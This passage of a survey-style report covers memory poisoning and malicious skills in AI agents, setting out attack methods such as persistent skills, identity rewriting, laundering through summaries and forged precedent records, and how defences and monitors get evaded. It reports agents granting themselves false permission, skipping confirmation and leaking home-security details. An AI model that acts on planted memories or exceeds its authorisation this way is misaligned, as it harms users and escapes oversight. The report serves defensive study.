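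Marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Catching malicious skills before anyone reports them is harder. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven marketplaces, of which two researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. The total included 262 previously undisclosed skills in three marketplaces that already had security checks. ClawHub added automatic screening after the first wave, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that remained available between February and May 2026. One hid its harmful content in a file too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent.

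One of the five, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a reviewer who checked the skill on the day of installation couldn't know what it would recommend a month later.

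Most of these cases involve no learning by the agent. A person installs a malicious skill, much as they might install a malicious phone app. In attacks such as SkillJack, by contrast, the agent writes the harmful skill from its own experience. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that most are familiar software attacks in a new form.

A few of the 703 alter the agent itself. After a single use, a skill called project-init makes every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, rewrite the agent's description of its identity and goals. These skills resemble the persistence in MemoryTrap and the identity attacks on OpenClaw, but someone published them for real users to install.

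### Whether attackers poison memories in practice

In November 2026, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reported that researchers were warning about the technique. Researchers' tests on Claude Code and OpenClaw show that a planted memory can lead an agent to do serious harm, but neither Microsoft nor the marketplace studies identify a person who lost money or data because an agent remembered something false. The real thefts in this area rely on ordinary malware, and stealing a password immediately is simpler than planting a memory and waiting for it to become useful. In June 2026, for instance, the European Union's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that, according to *SKILLLITE*, tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

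People outside research have also tried to plant memories. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to change real assistants' memories for commercial gain, using a technique cheap enough for ordinary marketing departments. The skills that rewrite an agent's identity files are another example, if those files count as memory.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than for other attacks. People notice when malware empties their wallet, but a user whose assistant recommends a slightly worse supplier has no reason to investigate, and the click or email responsible may be months old. Records of memory changes would help show whether such attacks have happened, but few users look at what their assistant has stored.

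### What developers' tests cover

Developers have made progress against prompt injection. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also reports rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a web-browsing agent. If those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%.

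These results come from Anthropic's own system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. They are for Opus 5, not its successor, Opus 5.5.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But attacks on Sol succeeded in a fifth of Gray Swan's tests, so Astra could be much more robust than Sol and still be easier to attack than Opus 5.

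A low rate matters less when the agent keeps what it reads. Against Opus 5, a single attempt in Gray Swan's test succeeded 0.2% of the time. If an agent read a hostile page every day and each visit carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one success in a year would be:

$$1 - 0.998^{365} \approx 0.52$$

The real figure is probably lower. If attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed about 3% of the time after 15 tries. The measured rate was 2.0%, which suggests that an attack that fails once tends to keep failing. But one successful attack may be enough if the agent has lasting memory.

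The published rates also don't separate attacks that end with the task from those that leave a note in the agent's memory for later. To tell them apart, a developer would have to test the agent again in a later session. A model that passes every injection test could still learn the route to the more expensive seller from the shop's rigged payment page, which contains no instructions.

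## Safeguards on what an agent may learn

Designers can check a lesson when the agent reads a page, saves a memory, retrieves that memory, or is about to act on it. Early checks have an advantage. Microsoft warns in *Guarding AI memory* (2026) that defences are often lower by the time a poisoned memory takes effect, because it does so away from the content that planted it.

The checks have to tell a genuine redesign of the printer-paper shop from a malicious one. The genuine redesign moves the payment button behind a menu but keeps the same seller and price. The malicious one lets orders go through only with the more expensive seller, and contains no instructions to the agent. Ideally, the agent would learn to use the new menu but not to use the more expensive seller.

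### Limits on what the agent reads and stores

The simplest rule is to let the agent learn only from an approved list of sources. This stops hostile web pages and emails, however cleverly worded, as long as outsiders can't post on the approved sites. Many shops and forums let sellers and visitors post. The rule also blocks a lot of useful learning. An agent that learned only from its own company's documents, for example, would never remember the shop's new menu.

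A narrower safeguard is a write policy, which limits the kinds of things an agent may save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends precise write policies as the first line of defence. It also recommends source isolation, which means the agent never treats outside text as the user's own words when deciding what to remember. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a defence with six settings for memory policy and retrieval screening, and assessed how well it reduces attacks and how useful the agent remains.

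Designers can also separate facts from instructions, so that the model can consult a memory without having to obey it. *Membrane* (2026) applies this to a memory of safety lessons that a guard model reads when it judges requests. Even when attackers wrote entries directly into the store, their success rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory. This separation should help against stored commands like those in zombie agents. It does much less against a false fact, such as a colleague's supposed new address, because the agent has to rely on some facts to do its work.

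### Scanning for suspicious text

A scanner that examines the text of a page or a candidate memory can catch crude commands, but a plausible falsehood contains little for it to detect. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content screen blocked none of 360 poisoned memories. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which even advanced detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries. Sunil and colleagues note that moderation tools also failed against MINJA, whose plausible false explanations looked harmless in context.

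Tests on newer models are somewhat more encouraging. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) covers six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tried instructions that an optimiser had refined against evasive attacks, and a scanner that tries to remove planted text from documents. These defences helped some models, but they were unreliable on others and when the attacker adapted to them. With the refined instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember.

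The same researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After training on as few as 125 documents, a probe given one poisoned document and one clean one rated the poisoned one more suspicious over 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals.

Scanners can also disrupt legitimate work. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites the AgentDojo test, in which false alarms from a prompt-injection detector lowered GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

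### Forcepoint's risk score

Instead of relying on one warning sign, a system can add up several. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes such a scheme for the security company Forcepoint. A gateway scores each candidate memory before the agent stores it:

| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording that tries to set the agent's future behaviour | 30 |
| A company, contact or web domain new to the organisation | 30 |
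| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as payments, suppliers or security contacts | 20 |

The gateway also considers the source's reputation, from low risk for a company wiki to high risk for an unknown web page, but Faizan assigns it no points. If the score is high, the system rejects the memory, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user. If a memory conflicts with an older one, the system always holds it until the user responds.

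This is a vendor's proposal, and Faizan does not report how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate memories it delays. He provides only a short simulation of one invented attack, with simpler rules than the proposal's. In the simulation, any memory that the user has not confirmed gets 25 points, and a word such as "support" or "booking" adds another 25. An unconfirmed but legitimate note that the booking office closes on Sundays would therefore reach the cut-off of 50, and the agent would refuse to use it.

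Under the full scheme, both redesigns of the paper shop score at least 60, because each conflicts with the old route and concerns a payment. The malicious redesign scores 90 if the office has never bought from the expensive seller. The genuine redesign would also score 90 if the shop had switched to an unfamiliar payment company. The scheme therefore sends both to a person.

### Labels for where a memory came from

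A provenance label doesn't depend on a memory's wording, so it can help against the plausible falsehoods that scanners miss. One way to use the label is to prefer trusted memories during retrieval:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + w \times \text{trust}$$

Suppose a trusted memory has a trust value of 1 and a web page has 0. An attacker may be able to word the page so that its similarity to the task is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the trusted memory. The weight w then has to be above 0.3 for the trusted memory to rank first. At that weight, an honest web memory with a similarity of 0.85 also ranks below the trusted one. *Utility Under Attack* concludes that this kind of weighting has no usable setting, because the advantage attackers can gain is about as large as the natural spread of similarity scores.

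*Membrane* reports that cutting the weight of unvetted entries to 0.1 kept any planted entries from surfacing. The same cut would presumably hide many legitimate entries until someone vetted them.

Labels can also control what enters a shared pool. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) uses them when an agent writes a memory, retrieves it, moves it from private to shared storage, or receives it from another agent. A memory that looked suspicious when it was written can stay restricted at the other steps. In the current software, however, reloading saved memory resets each agent's trust score to its default, so a restart erases any loss of trust.

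A more ambitious design, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), signs every memory cryptographically and also records which earlier memories influenced it. A new memory that depends strongly on an untrusted one is also treated as untrusted. No attack succeeded in scripted tests of three kinds of poisoning. But a language model helps judge which memories influenced which, and the guarantee holds only while the recorded links remain strong enough.

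### Agreement between memories

A-MemGuard looks for memories that conflict with the rest. When a task arrives, the agent retrieves several related memories, usually four in the experiments. The model works out separately what each one would lead it to do, and the software drops any memory that leads to reasoning too different from the rest. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid, and checks later plans against these lessons before the agent acts.

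Wei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and old by late 2026. The table shows how often attacks changed the final result. Ranges cover both models and two retrieval methods.

| Attack | Without A-MemGuard | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Records planted in a health-record agent | 100% | 6.4% to 36.2% |
| Records planted in a question-answering agent | 28.2% to 53.8% | 18.0% to 42.9% |
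| False reasoning planted through ordinary questions | 66.3% to 66.7% | 23.3% to 25.6% |

The researchers' headline figure, a cut of over 95%, is for retrieval, an earlier step in the health-record tests, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 2%. Some attacks still affected the outcome. On harmless health-record tasks, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 1.3 points. On harmless general questions, accuracy rose in three of the four set-ups.

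The defence assumes that most of the retrieved memories are genuine. When this was true in one health-record set-up, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack's success rate from 42% to about 4%. An attacker who can write many entries can make the assumption false. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, FARMA, which requires write access to the agent's memory. It plants three records stating that the agent has already carried out a safety check, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent.

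The same researchers built SENTINEL, a defence that checks the records for signs of forgery. Its most important layer scores five signs, such as a claim of more past cases than the memory contains. Each sign contributes at most 0.2, and the software rejects a record that scores above 0.5, so rejection requires at least three signs. The table gives FARMA's success rates with GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent and goal of the attack | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
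|---|---|---|---|
| Health records: import data without checking it | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering: skip verification | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping: buy without comparing products | 48% | 38% | 0% |

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 honest records, so its false-positive rate on similar records is probably below 1%. But the researchers had compiled its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates. When they tested it against an attacker who knew the list and paraphrased to avoid it, SENTINEL's main layer gave no significant protection.

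*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) proposes checking the metadata of memory entries instead of their wording, because a coordinated group of planted entries may stand out there even if each one reads normally. *MEMSAD* (2026) checks each entry when it is written to memory, which takes about two milliseconds and avoids having to compare memories again for every task. The paper suggests combining this check with A-MemGuard.

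Consensus checks are particularly unreliable when the environment has really changed. If three memories describe the shop's old button and one describes the new menu, the correct memory is the outlier. If GLOVE has already deleted the three old memories, there is nothing to compare the new one with. *MemForm* (2026) uses an adapted A-MemGuard that skips validation when there is only one record, without treating that record as safe. The first record of a redesign, genuine or malicious, is often the only one and therefore skips validation.

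### How a memory loses its origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, raises the more basic objection that most of these defences decide whether an agent may act on a memory based on the memory's content or recorded history, and an attacker can influence both. Louck calls the result laundering and describes three ways it can happen.

In the first, the agent reads a hostile page and saves the main point in its own words, so the memory looks like the agent's own note and may lose its link to the page. In the second, a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. If the office's search tool returns a seller's false claim, for example, the claim appears to come from the tool. In the third, the attacker plants several items that make the same claim, creating a false appearance of agreement.

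Louck defines the weakness formally. A defence D assigns each memory x one of three levels of authority: untrusted, agent or trusted. The defence is malleable if some laundering step τ can raise that level without genuine approval:

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

Louck used software to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. In this model, any defence that relied on content, or on links derived from content, let an attack through. A defence that fixed each memory's authority by its origin, at the time the agent wrote the memory, blocked attacks in all 3,270 states. Louck worked out part of the argument for larger systems by hand.

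Louck then compared versions of each defence on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. Lineage tracks what each memory came from, as MemLineage does. Single-session information-flow control separates trusted from untrusted data within one session. The last column counts legitimate actions that independent trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed actions allowed |
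|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lineage caught manufactured agreement but failed against attacks through summaries and trusted tools. A stricter version refused any memory whose history was unclear. It stopped the attacks through summaries, but those through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time. It also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

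These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the older defences. Louck's content scorer accepts a claim if two memories contain it, so manufactured agreement is almost guaranteed to succeed. The single-session controls were designed for agents whose stored memory is clean, so their failure mainly shows that they were meant for a different problem. Louck also ran a fairer test of content scoring, using a language model to rate how malicious each memory looked. At the strictest setting, it blocked every laundered attack but also every legitimate action. When it allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. No setting in between did well at both blocking attacks and allowing legitimate actions.

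*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes much the same problem with summaries, which can preserve the harmful action while removing the malicious wording and the evidence that the action came from an untrusted source.

### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, labels each memory by the channel it arrived through. A summary inherits the lowest trust level among its sources, and a tool's output is untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were. The agent can still read an untrusted memory, but it cannot use a value from that memory, such as a payee's name, in a payment or other consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support the value or the user approves that exact action.

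In longer tasks where the agent looked things up before acting, attacks succeeded 61.7% of the time without this defence and never with it. With Mem0, a widely used memory system, the defence cut the rate from 50% to zero, and the agent carried out the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as before. When Louck removed the corroboration rule, which lets trusted sources support an untrusted value, attacks still failed but success on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%, so the rule mainly preserves the agent's usefulness.

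The tests assume that every label is correct. Given correct labels, the rule blocks an untrusted payee whatever the attacker writes, which makes the zero success rates less surprising. Labeling channels correctly may be difficult in real products. For example, a request planted by a "Summarize with AI" button could easily get the user's label. TMA-NM also controls only actions, so an untrusted memory could still lead an assistant to recommend a worse paper supplier, as long as a person placed the order.

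The two trusted sources also have to be independent. Louck requires them to have separate identities and administration and no shared source of data. In a test with three models, attacks that compromised one source never succeeded, while attacks that compromised two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. When the two compromised sources shared a provider, simply counting sources still let 67% of attacks through, but applying Louck's requirements stopped them all. Ten customers who visit the same hostile page likewise count as only one source of evidence about it.

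Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, lists no independent reproduction of these results. Louck also acknowledges that nobody has measured how often two independent trusted sources exist for routine actions. Without two such sources, the agent has to ask its user.

### Testing a lesson before relying on it

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can try a lesson without real consequences. It suits skills that contain code, because the operator can watch for attempts to read passwords or contact outside servers. The test works only if the sandbox resembles the real environment and any harmful behaviour appears during the trial. An office can copy its own software but not the shop's server, and the shop's owner may recognise a trial order and treat it differently.

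The malicious redesign would still pass a simple trial, because the order goes through. A test that also compared the total price with last month's would catch it, so what a test measures matters as much as whether it is isolated.

*MemGuard* (2026) shows that testing what an agent learns can improve its performance. The system stores the results of automatic checks with each memory and uses them to decide which lessons to admit, combine or retire. Agents did better with it than with ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On the web tasks in WebArena, the improvement was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points. The researchers did not test the system against an attacker, and a check that only confirmed that an order was completed would approve a lesson to buy from the expensive seller.

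Another safeguard is to test whether a lesson works beyond the cases that produced it. This targets attacks like Obsessive Experience Poisoning. Debate among several agents prevented more than half of that attack's effect. If trials are independent, a rule that fails in half of ordinary tasks has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five trials. A backdoor that takes effect in one task in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 trials. These tests are therefore good at finding bad general rules but poor at finding rare triggers. They can also reject useful exceptions. The paper shop's new menu is no help in any other shop, so a lesson about it should be labelled with the shop's name and tested only there.

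### Asking a person or stopping adaptation

A person can notice that the seller has changed even if every automatic check passes, but only if the approval request includes the relevant details and the person reads them. The message "the payment route has changed" would fit both redesigns, while one listing the old and new seller and price would make the difference obvious. Louck's approvals cover a single action, including its exact value and amount, so an attacker cannot substitute another payee after the user agrees.

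Agents can misremember permission with no attacker involved. An agent might record approval for one purchase as standing permission to buy from that seller. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested seven models that kept records of what an agent was allowed to do in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. With one type of memory, the models created false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Safeguards reduced the problem but could also reject legitimate actions. Approvals should therefore expire after use instead of becoming ordinary memories.

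Freezing adaptation removes the update step, so no new lesson can enter memory, though a hostile page can still mislead the agent during the current task. Freezing also preserves any harmful lesson already in memory, so the agent needs to be clean beforehand. How much performance a frozen agent loses depends on how much its environment changes. In the GLOVE experiments, agents with plain memory failed every time once the shop had changed.

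An operator can freeze some parts of an agent and let others change. The office could let the agent update its record of where buttons are, but not its list of sellers, its spending limits or its own safety checks.

### False alarms in ordinary use

Bhowmik measured how often defences block harmless material, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on half of LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. All the material was harmless, so each blocked item was a false alarm.

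| Defence | Items wrongly blocked | Extra text processed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for common injection phrases | 0% | 0% |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Model that judges each memory at retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The retrieval check made more than five times as many mistakes as the check before storage. This may be because it was given only a short memory, without the original message or the user's question. It also judged the same memories repeatedly, so it dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, the content justified dropping only two, and 26 were relevant to the question.

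Little of this showed up in accuracy, and no defence caused a detectable loss, though the study could have missed a loss of a few points. An agent that loses one relevant memory often has others that lead to the same answer, but an agent that has visited a redesigned shop only once has no other memory of the new design. Bhowmik also tried a provenance check, but the conversations lacked the labels it needed, so its lack of false alarms is not evidence in its favour.

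### The two redesigns compared

The table applies the checks to the paper shop. The outcomes are inferences from how the checks work, since none of these studies tested this case.

| Check | Malicious redesign | Genuine redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing from web pages | Stops the lesson | Also blocks it |
| Scan for hidden instructions | Misses it, because there are none | Allows it immediately |
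| Forcepoint's risk score | Holds it for a person | Also holds it |
| Compare with older memories | Probably rejects it at first | Probably rejects it too |
| Place a trial order | Accepts it, unless the test checks the price | Allows it after the trial |
| Require trusted support for the seller and price | Stops it, unless both are already approved | Allows it if both are unchanged |
| Ask a person | Stops it if the person notices the seller or price | Delays it until the person replies |
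| Freeze adaptation | Stops the lesson | Also blocks it |

Requiring trusted support for the seller and price, but not for the page's layout, best separates useful lessons from harmful ones. The agent can learn at once that the payment button is behind a menu, but it takes the seller and the highest acceptable price from a list that the office maintains and nothing on the web can change. An attacker could still waste the agent's time with broken buttons or change a detail the office forgot to protect, such as the delivery address. The office would also have to update the list whenever an honest seller raised its price above the limit.

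The acceptable delay depends on how often the environment changes. If a shop changes every 30 days and a person takes one day to approve each new route, the agent's knowledge is out of date about 3% of the time. If an agent tracks prices that change every day, the same delay would make each lesson obsolete by the time someone approved it.

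## Detecting, containing and undoing a harmful lesson

Suppose every safeguard has failed, and the printer-paper agent's memory now lists the expensive seller as the office's usual supplier. Nothing looks wrong when the agent stores this. The harm starts with the next order, and by the time anyone notices, the agent may have learned other lessons that depend on this one.

### Watching an agent over many sessions

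Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks included backdoors and attempts to shift an agent's behaviour gradually. According to the colleague's own account, republished by Stuff, both kinds could get past tests that judged one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also made the agent look worse at one stage and better at the next before they took full effect. A tester who stopped when behaviour returned to normal would therefore miss the poisoning. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many attacks a longer test would catch.

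A gradual attack can pass every check if each check looks only at the latest change. Suppose the office flags any order priced more than 5% above the previous one, and the seller gets the agent to accept a rise of 4% each month. Every order passes, but after a year the office is paying 60% more. A check against last year's price would catch this.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests an agent over a longer series of tasks, with the agent updating its memory after each one. The attacker can alter what a tool returns in one session, but not the user's requests, the memory software or later tool results, so harm in a later session must have come through memory. The benchmark also separates poison that simply stays in memory from poison that the agent rewrites into new entries, which is harder to clean up.

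An office could run a similar test on its own agent by making two copies, removing a suspect memory from one, and giving both the same month of tasks. If only the copy with the memory keeps choosing the expensive seller, the memory is probably responsible. The office would need to repeat the test a few times, since agents don't always make the same choice twice.

### Which memory caused the action

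Investigators need to know which memories the agent read before they can suspect a particular one. A log of tool calls may not show this, because in many designs the software loads memories automatically. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), an attack through automatic loading can succeed without the retrieval appearing in such a log. The software therefore has to record retrievals as well as tool calls.

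Even with that record, the most suspicious-looking memory may be harmless. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another reads like a routine note but contains the attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the routine note stops the agent from leaking the user's login details.

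DriftGuard learns to recognise such memories from experiments like the two-copy test. The researchers restore an agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice, once with its memories unchanged and once after a language model has removed the suspected harmful content from one of them. They then check for four differences:

- the agent's next action changed
- an attack that had succeeded now failed
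- a policy violation no longer happened
- a task that had failed now succeeded

They run each comparison three times and take the majority result. This is far too slow to do while a user waits. With four memories, each action in the training data needs about 15 continuations. Pan and colleagues therefore train a smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the four results from what is known before the agent acts: the task, the steps so far, the memory in question and the other memories retrieved with it. The memory's risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities:

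$$s = \max(\hat y_{\text{action}},\ \hat y_{\text{attack}},\ \hat y_{\text{violation}},\ \hat y_{\text{task}})$$

If the score reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory to remove the harmful part before the agent reads it.

The table shows how well this worked on three sets of poisoned memories when the agent under attack used GPT-5.6 Luna. Both detectors were set to flag 10% of the harmless memories. The last column is calculated from the others.

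| Test set | Share of memories that were harmful | Harmful memories caught by Claude Opus 5 | Harmful memories caught by DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

DriftGuard beat a much larger model given a few examples. But it still missed between a quarter and a half of the harmful memories, and most of its alarms were false. In an office where one memory in 1,000 was harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct at this setting.

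A false alarm does less damage here than in a system that deletes whatever it flags, because most of a rewritten memory should survive. But when the researchers lowered the threshold until the system rewrote nearly every memory, agents completed far fewer tasks.

DriftGuard did better as a live defence than these detection rates suggest. Across three other benchmarks and three kinds of attack, attacks succeeded 19.7% to 77.4% of the time with no defence, 7.0% to 13.7% with A-MemGuard, and 3.3% to 6.2% with DriftGuard. Agents also completed more tasks. The thresholds in these tests were low, between 0.03 and 0.10, so DriftGuard may have rewritten many memories on weak evidence. Some of the improvement may also come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the rewriting.

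DriftGuard added a modest 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to each task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for A-MemGuard. Rewriting took about 80% of DriftGuard's added time. Replaying the agent's actions directly took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

One weakness is that the method changes a single memory at a time, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge cannot capture how memories act together. If an agent retrieves two copies of the same false note, neutralising either one leaves the other in place, so the agent behaves as before and neither copy appears responsible. The zombie-agent attack would produce this situation because it relied on many planted copies. The method also depends on a language model to find the harmful part of a memory, and an accurate note that last month's order went through with the expensive seller doesn't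 obviously have a harmful part.

### Limits that learning cannot change

A detector that misses so much needs a second defence that works whatever the agent has learned. Another instruction to the model is a poor choice for this. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested a defence written into the prompts of OpenClaw and Claude Code. The defence substantially reduced how often the agents stored malicious instructions, but gave limited protection once the instructions were in memory.

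Narrow permissions work better because other software enforces them. The office could give its agent no access to the address book and a payment card that works only for orders of up to $60 from approved sellers. Nothing in the agent's memory can change which payments the bank accepts. The card also needs a monthly limit, because otherwise the agent could spend any amount by placing repeated $60 orders.

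Rules about when to ask for confirmation also have to be stored outside the agent's memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home agent that an attacker taught to share information with an after-sales group without asking again. In all four set-ups examined, the agent later sent the group the status of the home's devices, details about its locks and cameras, and an overview of its network. The agent could skip confirmation because asking was only a habit. If the software that sent the messages had required confirmation, the agent would still have had to ask, despite the planted memory.

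*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* shows how an attacker can exploit security rules that are meant to improve after each attack. The attacker carries out a real attack without writing anything into the defence's memory, and the defence writes its own policy in response. That policy still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. In the paper shop, a defence that had seen one fraudulent payment page might learn to block every payment page that had changed, and the office would run out of paper. An attacker can't broaden fixed rules, though they can be too broad from the start.

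A person should decide whether to take any action that nobody can undo. *When AI Agents Misremember* (Berkowitz, 2025), a summary of research at Princeton, called hard-coded user approval inconvenient but the most reliable defence then available. Yin and Du recommend the same for irreversible probes in GLOVE. The approval screen should take the seller and price from the pending order, not from the agent's description of it. An agent with a poisoned memory may sincerely describe the expensive seller as "our usual supplier", and a busy employee will probably approve the order.

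### Harm that stays within the limits

None of this helps much if the agent only gives advice. Suppose an employee asks it to compare paper suppliers, it recommends the expensive one, and the employee places the order. The agent has used no forbidden tool and spent no money. A person approved the purchase, but relied on the bad advice. The companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations in assistants' memories wanted this kind of influence. TechRadar describes a similar scenario from Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads hidden text on a page about travel disruption and later recommends the travel provider named there.

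DriftGuard could miss this too. When it checks whether a memory changed the agent's action, it ignores text that doesn't carry out an action, such as a recommendation. The memory would count as harmful only if it also led to an attack, a policy violation or a failed task, as the researchers define them.

Omissions are harder still to notice. If the agent leaves the cheapest seller off its list, the employee sees nothing to question. The office could put the same question to a copy of the agent with no memory and compare the two lists. If a seller appeared only on the copy's list, the employee could ask why. The difference wouldn't prove an attack, because the agent's memory should affect its advice, for example by ruling out a seller that once delivered the wrong paper.

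Small losses can also add up without exceeding any limit. An agent that overpays by $8 on each monthly order stays under a $60 cap indefinitely. Only a check of total spending against the market price would show the overpayment.

### What a reset leaves in place

Starting a new conversation clears a misbehaving agent's short-term memory, but the harmful lesson is in long-term memory, so the agent will retrieve it again. Starting over also doesn't undo any orders the agent has placed or emails it has sent.

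*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose how to recover from a particular failure. "Drift" here means an agent's departure from its task, not a change in its environment. The choice depends on whether the agent changed anything outside itself and whether the cause of the failure is still present.

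| What happened | Example | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only read things, and the cause has gone | It misread a price once | Return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue |
| The agent only read things, but the cause remains | A hostile email is still in the inbox | Return to the earlier point with a warning about the cause |
| The agent changed something | It placed an order | Undo the change if possible, then return to the earlier point; otherwise ask a person |

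Because the poison stays in long-term memory, the agent will probably repeat its mistake unless someone cleans the memory before the agent resumes.

The method works backwards through the agent's steps, starting where a separate detector indicates the trouble probably began. A small language model checks whether that step served the user's task. If not, the model lists any changes the agent made and uses the documentation of the applications involved to judge which are reversible. For example, it may be possible to cancel an order, but usually not to recall an email. The model then moves to the previous step. Once it has found several normal steps in a row, it stops and decides whether to rewind the conversation or hand the case to a person.

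The current version rewinds the conversation only if the agent changed nothing outside it. Otherwise it writes a report for a person, even when the change is reversible. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal to future work. They tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and report that it generally made correct decisions when it had information about where the problem began.

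A backward search that stops after a run of normal steps can miss earlier damage. Suppose the agent goes wrong in steps 4 to 6, behaves normally in steps 7 to 9, and goes wrong again in step 10, where the detector flags it. If three normal steps end the search, the method checks steps 9, 8 and 7, then stops before reaching the order that the agent placed in step 5. The researchers recognise that agents can alternate like this, but their method assumes that every step after the first bad one is also bad.

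### Snapshots and their price

An operator can remove a lesson from long-term memory without finding it by restoring a snapshot, a copy of the agent saved before the lesson arrived. The snapshot has to include everything the agent can change. Restoring only the memory database would leave a poisoned skill in place, and the attacker in the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code also altered settings and a start-up file.

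The operator also needs to know when the agent learned the bad lesson. If an office keeps snapshots for 30 days and the bad lesson is 40 days old, every snapshot contains it. Restoring an older snapshot would remove the bad lesson, but also every good lesson learned since. An agent that learns two useful things a week would lose 20 of them in a ten-week rollback.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, scores recovery in a way that takes this loss into account:

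$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2 \times E \times U}{E + U} \times R$$

Here E is the share of poison removed, U the share of useful memory kept, and R how well the system keeps the poison from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero, because E is zero in the first case and U is zero in the second. A clean-up that removed 90% of the poison and kept 60% of the useful memory would score 0.72 if none of the poison returned, and 0.36 if R were 0.5.

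The test used 30 poisoned entries. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the entries were plausible false facts. Rollback and records of where each memory came from worked instead. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true and trusted memory while preserving the rest of memory, because deleting the entry would also delete the true fact. The software quarantines these entries for a person to edit.

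### What an incomplete repair leaves behind

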